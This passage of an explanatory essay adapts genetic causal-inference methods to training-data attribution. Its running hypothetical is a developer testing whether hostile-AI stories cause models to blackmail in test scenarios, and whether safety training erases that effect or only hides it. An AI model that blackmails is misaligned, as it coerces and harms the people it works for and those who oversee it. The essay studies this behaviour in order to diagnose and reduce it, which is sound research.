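Researchers can test only the first assumption directly. The third fails if, for example, a variant affects appetite and also, separately, the body's response to insulin, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. The ratio also requires a fourth assumption. The simplest is that a unit of exposure has the same effect on everyone. If researchers instead assume only that the allele never lowers anyone's exposure, the ratio gives an average effect for the people whose exposure the allele changes, much as a family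 study averages over the children of heterozygous parents.

The second assumption can fail for the same reasons that an ordinary GWAS is confounded, including assortative mating and parental effects. In 2020 Brumpton and colleagues examined how much this matters in 61,008 siblings from Norway and the UK Biobank and about 220,000 more from the genetic testing company 23andMe.

| Effect estimated | Ordinary method | Comparing siblings | 23andMe siblings |
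|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of BMI on diabetes risk | +0.82 points | +1.01 points | +0.69 points |
| 1 unit of BMI on risk of high blood pressure | +1.59 points | +1.13 points | +1.26 points |
| 10 cm of height on education | +0.17 years | 0.00 years | 0.00 years |
| 1 unit of BMI on education | −0.03 years | 0.00 years | 0.00 years |

The two medical effects remained and the two effects on education disappeared. For BMI and education, the first sibling estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original estimate of −0.03, since its 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.05. The 23andMe interval, from −0.02 to 0.02, excluded −0.03.

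Sankararaman, in *Leveraging family data to design Mendelian randomization that is provably robust*, describes a related test that uses the parents' genotypes to simulate other children they could have had. It then checks whether the genetically predicted exposure is more strongly associated with the outcome in the real children than in the simulated ones. Ancestry and the parents' choice of partner can't produce such a difference, because they are the same for both groups, but a second route from the variant to the outcome can. Random inheritance therefore protects the independence assumption but not the exclusion assumption, and the same is true of random inclusion of documents.

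### The same ratio for documents

No published study appears to have used this ratio with training documents, so the following case is hypothetical. A developer suspects that models blackmail because they know how AIs behave in fiction. The developer writes short plot summaries, flips a coin to decide which training runs include them, and gives each finished model a quiz on fictional AIs, scored from 0 to 1. The summaries raise the quiz score by 0.20 and the blackmail rate by 0.05. The implied effect of knowledge is

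0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25,

so raising the quiz score by 0.1 would raise the blackmail rate by 2.5 percentage points. If the standard error of the 0.05 is 0.02, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.05 to 0.45, even with no uncertainty about the quiz.

The ratio has this meaning only if the summaries affect blackmail by no other route. Let θ be the true effect of knowledge, γ the documents' effect on knowledge and π their effect on the behavior by all other routes. The ratio then equals

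θ + π/γ.

If 0.03 of the 0.05 comes from other routes, the true effect of knowledge is 0.10 instead of 0.25. The error is larger when the documents teach less. With γ at 0.02, the same 0.03 would add 1.5 to the ratio, an impossibly large effect for one score between 0 and 1 to have on another.

Training on a document is very likely to have side effects because a neural network uses the same weights for all text. Training on a plot summary, for example, may make threats more probable as a continuation, or make the model write more dramatically, whether or not it memorizes the plot. Genetic variants have side effects too, but many act first on a particular gene, which narrows the possible routes, while a document has no comparable first step.

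One way for the developer to look for such side effects is to teach the same facts through different kinds of text. Suppose encyclopedia entries raise the quiz score by 0.10 and blackmail by 0.025, again a ratio of 0.25, while full stories raise them by 0.20 and 0.15, a ratio of 0.75. Then the stories, at least, probably also affect blackmail by another route. Geneticists similarly compare the ratios from many variants, and sometimes take the median so that a minority of faulty variants has little effect on the estimate. Agreement between the ratios would be reassuring but not conclusive, because all the texts could share a side effect, for example from mentioning AI often.

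A sharper check is to test models that already get full marks on the quiz. More summaries can't raise their score, so if the summaries still increase blackmail, the extra blackmail didn't come from anything the quiz measures. The developer could also add summaries with the same style and vocabulary but scrambled plots. These should leave the quiz score unchanged, and any effect on blackmail would again point to another route.

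### Causes that explain little

A causal effect can be useful even when nobody knows its route. Madole and Harden (2023), in *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, argue that within-family genetic effects are causal in the same sense as the average effect of treatment in a randomized trial. They call both kinds of cause shallow, meaning that the cause works only in combination with many others, its effect varies between people, and finding it doesn't explain how it works. Their example of a deep cause is having two faulty copies of one gene, which consistently produces cystic fibrosis by a known process.

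They illustrate a shallow cause with a trial that began in Michigan in the early 1960s and randomly assigned disadvantaged children to an intensive preschool program. By age 40, those who had attended had been arrested less than half as often as the control group. But three of the six people with the most criminal charges had attended, and the program's benefits had seemed to fade entirely in middle childhood, so it is unclear how the program reduced crime.

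Critics object to the comparison with trials. In *Ancestry and Education*, Turkheimer calls within-family genetic associations only "quasi-causal" and imagines a society that discriminates against redheads. Red-haired children would get less schooling than their siblings without red hair, so a family study would find that alleles for red hair have a direct effect on education. Turkheimer concludes that family studies are better at refuting causal claims than at confirming them, and that confirming one requires understanding the mechanism well enough that hidden confounders are no longer a worry.

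Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Under the definition of a genetic effect given at the start, the red-hair alleles do cause less schooling, because the same child with different alleles would have stayed in school longer. Turkheimer accepts that they would be causal "in some distal sense". But the comparison with studies of twins in which one has divorced goes too far, because chance decides which of a parent's alleles a child receives, while nobody assigns divorces at random. The stronger point is that the estimate alone can't show whether the alleles act through discrimination or through a difference in ability, which call for different responses.

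Turkheimer's reply to Madole and Harden, *On the big list of causes* (2023), adds that the causal part is small: polygenic scores explain under 5% of the variation within families for even the most studied traits. Madole and Harden answer that this is about as large as the effects of major changes in a child's environment, such as adoption into a better-off family. That is a fair defense of the score as a whole, but the score combines thousands of variants, and a large combined effect doesn't show what any one of them does. In another reply, Lynch and colleagues compare the score to a drug in which each pill contains a random selection from thousands of weak ingredients. Madole and Harden respond that many social programs are mixtures too, which is true but doesn't make the programs or the scores easier to explain.

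A group of documents is also a mixture. Suppose that removing 50,000 documents lowers a model's blackmail rate from 30% to 20%, for unknown reasons. The developer can use this result immediately by leaving the documents out, an option geneticists don't have with people's alleles. But that could be the wrong response if there is an equivalent of the red-hair problem. Perhaps the documents gave the model a melodramatic style, and the program that grades the tests counts melodrama as threats. The documents would then really raise scores on the blackmail test, but the developer ought to fix the grader instead of removing them.

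Knowing the route also helps predict the effects of other changes. If the documents matter because they depict AIs as desperate to survive, new stories with that theme should have a similar effect even without any blackmail. If they matter because they contain many examples of threatening letters, the developer should also look at crime fiction. The removal experiment fits both explanations equally well.

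### Why polygenic scores travel badly

The causal effect τ is defined for one training recipe, so an accurate estimate for one model may be wrong for another. Polygenic scores can similarly lose much of their accuracy when applied to a different population. In a commentary on Madole and Harden's article, Syed cites a 2018 study of education in 1.1 million people of European ancestry. The resulting score explained 10.6% of the variation in education among people of similar ancestry, but 85% less, or about 1.6%, among Black Americans. Accuracy also varies with age, sex and social class among people of the same ancestry.

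A score can lose accuracy even if every causal effect stays the same. Suppose a score uses a marker that has no effect itself but correlates with a causal variant at 0.9 in one population and 0.3 in another. The marker captures 81% of the variation due to the causal variant in the first population (0.9²) and 9% in the second (0.3²), a fall of 89%. Causal effects can also change. Studies that Madole and Harden review suggest that genes matter more for education where barriers of class and gender are lower.

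Data attribution findings can fail to carry over to other models in two ways. A developer might find that removing forum posts reduces blackmail because the forums in that corpus are full of reprinted AI stories. In a corpus with different forums, removing the posts might do nothing, even though the stories have the same effect. Carefully grouping near-copies protects against this mistake, but it doesn't help if the stories themselves have a different effect on a larger model or one trained with other settings.

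### From small models to large ones

The evidence that effects carry over between model sizes is fairly encouraging. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection methods. They compared how the choice of dataset affected the models' loss on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. For models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

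The small models' losses tracked those of the large model even on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. This partly answers König and colleagues' concern that emergent behaviors, which appear only above a certain model size, can't be studied in smaller models. A small model that never blackmails might still assign more probability to a blackmailing reply after training on certain documents. But it might do so because it has learned the wording of threats, while a larger model blackmails because it has worked out that a threat would succeed.

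Khaddaj and colleagues also computed influence scores with small image classifiers and tested how well the scores predicted the behavior of a large one. On ImageNet, scores from a classifier 1,000 times smaller achieved a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the large classifier itself. The gap is small, but even an LDS of 0.21 indicates poor prediction. The team acknowledges that better attribution methods might depend more on model size.

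A high correlation across datasets also doesn't mean the effects are equally large in both models. If three changes to the data raise a small model's blackmail rate by 2, 4 and 6 points and a large model's by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect, but the effects in the large model are a tenth the size. The ten datasets also differed far more than two versions of one corpus with and without some stories, and datasets with small differences are much easier to rank in the wrong order.

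For fine-tuning data, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between the performance of selected subsets in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in a 7-billion-parameter model. Good subsets mostly stayed competitive, but their order changed. The smaller model's ranking is accurate enough to help choose which experiments to run on the larger model, but not to replace those experiments.

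### When other settings reverse the result

Changing other training settings can matter more than changing the model's size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on the web dataset DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better validation loss and benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate. Each result was averaged over three seeds.

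They explain such reversals with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, *L* the training loss and *V* the validation loss, the step changes *V* by approximately

−η ∇*V* · ∇*L* + (η²/2) ∇*L*ᵀ *H* ∇*L*,

where *H* describes the curvature of *V*. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is usually the penalty for moving too far. Suppose dataset A improves the validation loss by η − 4η² and dataset B by 0.8η − 2η². At η = 0.05, A gives the larger improvement (0.040 against 0.035). At η = 0.15, B does (0.075 against 0.060). A researcher who tried only one of these learning rates would get a correct answer for that rate and could easily mistake it for a fact about the data.

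The team argues that developers should compare each dataset at its own best settings, since they will tune the settings anyway before a large run. This comparison measures a different causal effect from τ, because the rest of the recipe changes along with the data. It is more useful for choosing a corpus but less useful for explaining why an existing model blackmails, because that model was trained with only one set of settings.

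Tuning every small run would take too much compute, so Wang and colleagues suggest training small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 datasets by the small model's validation loss and compared the ranking with that from fully tuned billion-parameter models. Lowering the small model's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation to above 0.95. This is a strong result for general data quality, but it may not extend to behaviors that a model learns only after a lot of training, since a model trained at a tiny rate stays close to its initial weights.

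Substituting fine-tuning for pretraining can also mislead. Many researchers can't afford to repeat pretraining, so they fine-tune a finished model on documents instead. According to König and colleagues, this exaggerates how much models memorize, because fine-tuning often repeats the same documents many times, whereas a model usually sees a pretraining document once and may soon forget it. Fine-tuning a model on hostile-AI stories could similarly produce much more blackmail than pretraining on them did.

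The values of individual examples may carry over to other models less well than the general mixture does. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) used a Qwen model to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.2-3B, and the selection gave no advantage over the comparison method (a difference of −0.030, *p* = 0.45). Keeping the mixture from Qwen but recalculating the value of each example with Llama produced an advantage of 0.091 (*p* = 0.0067). Each comparison had only five runs, so this evidence is suggestive rather than firm. It fits the OLMo 2 twin study, in which the average effect survived post-training much better than the effects for individual pairs did.

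The research on height seems to show the opposite because its weak estimates shared a bias, which accumulated when they were summed. Errors that are random from one document to the next cancel in a sum. Measuring a group's effect by randomly including the whole group also avoids the shared bias, because it doesn't require adding up individual scores.

### Interactions with other data and later training

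The effect of one group of documents can also depend on what else is in the training corpus. Suppose a model blackmails in 15% of test scenarios when its corpus contains neither hostile-AI stories nor documents about the model's intended character. The rate is 25% with only the stories, 5% with only the character documents and 7% with both. The stories then add 10 percentage points without the character documents and 2 with them. An experiment that included each group at random would yield the average, 6 points, which is wrong in both cases.

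A developer measures this interaction by subtracting one difference from the other, and the result has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction of one standard deviation therefore takes about 128 runs, compared with 32 for an average effect of that size. Twenty groups of documents form 190 pairs, so a developer can realistically test only the few pairs that seem most likely to interact. For hostile-AI stories, documents about the model's intended character are an obvious first choice, because developers now write them to change how a model behaves.

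Later training can interact with earlier data in the same way and hide its effect. Suppose that, before safety training, a model trained on certain stories blackmails in 30% of tests and a model trained without them does so in 20%. After safety training, neither blackmails in any of 1,000 test scenarios. The measured effect is now zero, which is correct for the finished models on those tests to within about 0.3 percentage points, but the models may still differ in ways the tests no longer reveal. Genetic effects can also depend on later conditions. Madole and Harden cite correlational studies in which alleles linked to high BMI matter more in people who are sedentary or consume more sweetened drinks.

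The distinction matters because other people may train the model further. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with more unsafe requests, so a customer might undo part of the safety training without meaning to. If, after this fine-tuning, the model trained on the stories blackmailed in 10% of scenarios and the other model in 2%, the stories would have had a lasting effect that the developer's tests had missed.

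In OpenAI's experiment with midtraining documents, later training shrank the differences between models. That training may have erased most of the documents' effect or only hidden it. A developer could look for a hidden effect by comparing the log-probabilities the models assign to misaligned replies, which can differ even when neither model ever gives such a reply. A more demanding test is to fine-tune both models on the same harmless data, with several seeds, and repeat the behavioral tests. If the gap widens again, the later training had only hidden the effect. If it doesn't, the effect may be gone, or exposing it may take a different kind of fine-tuning.
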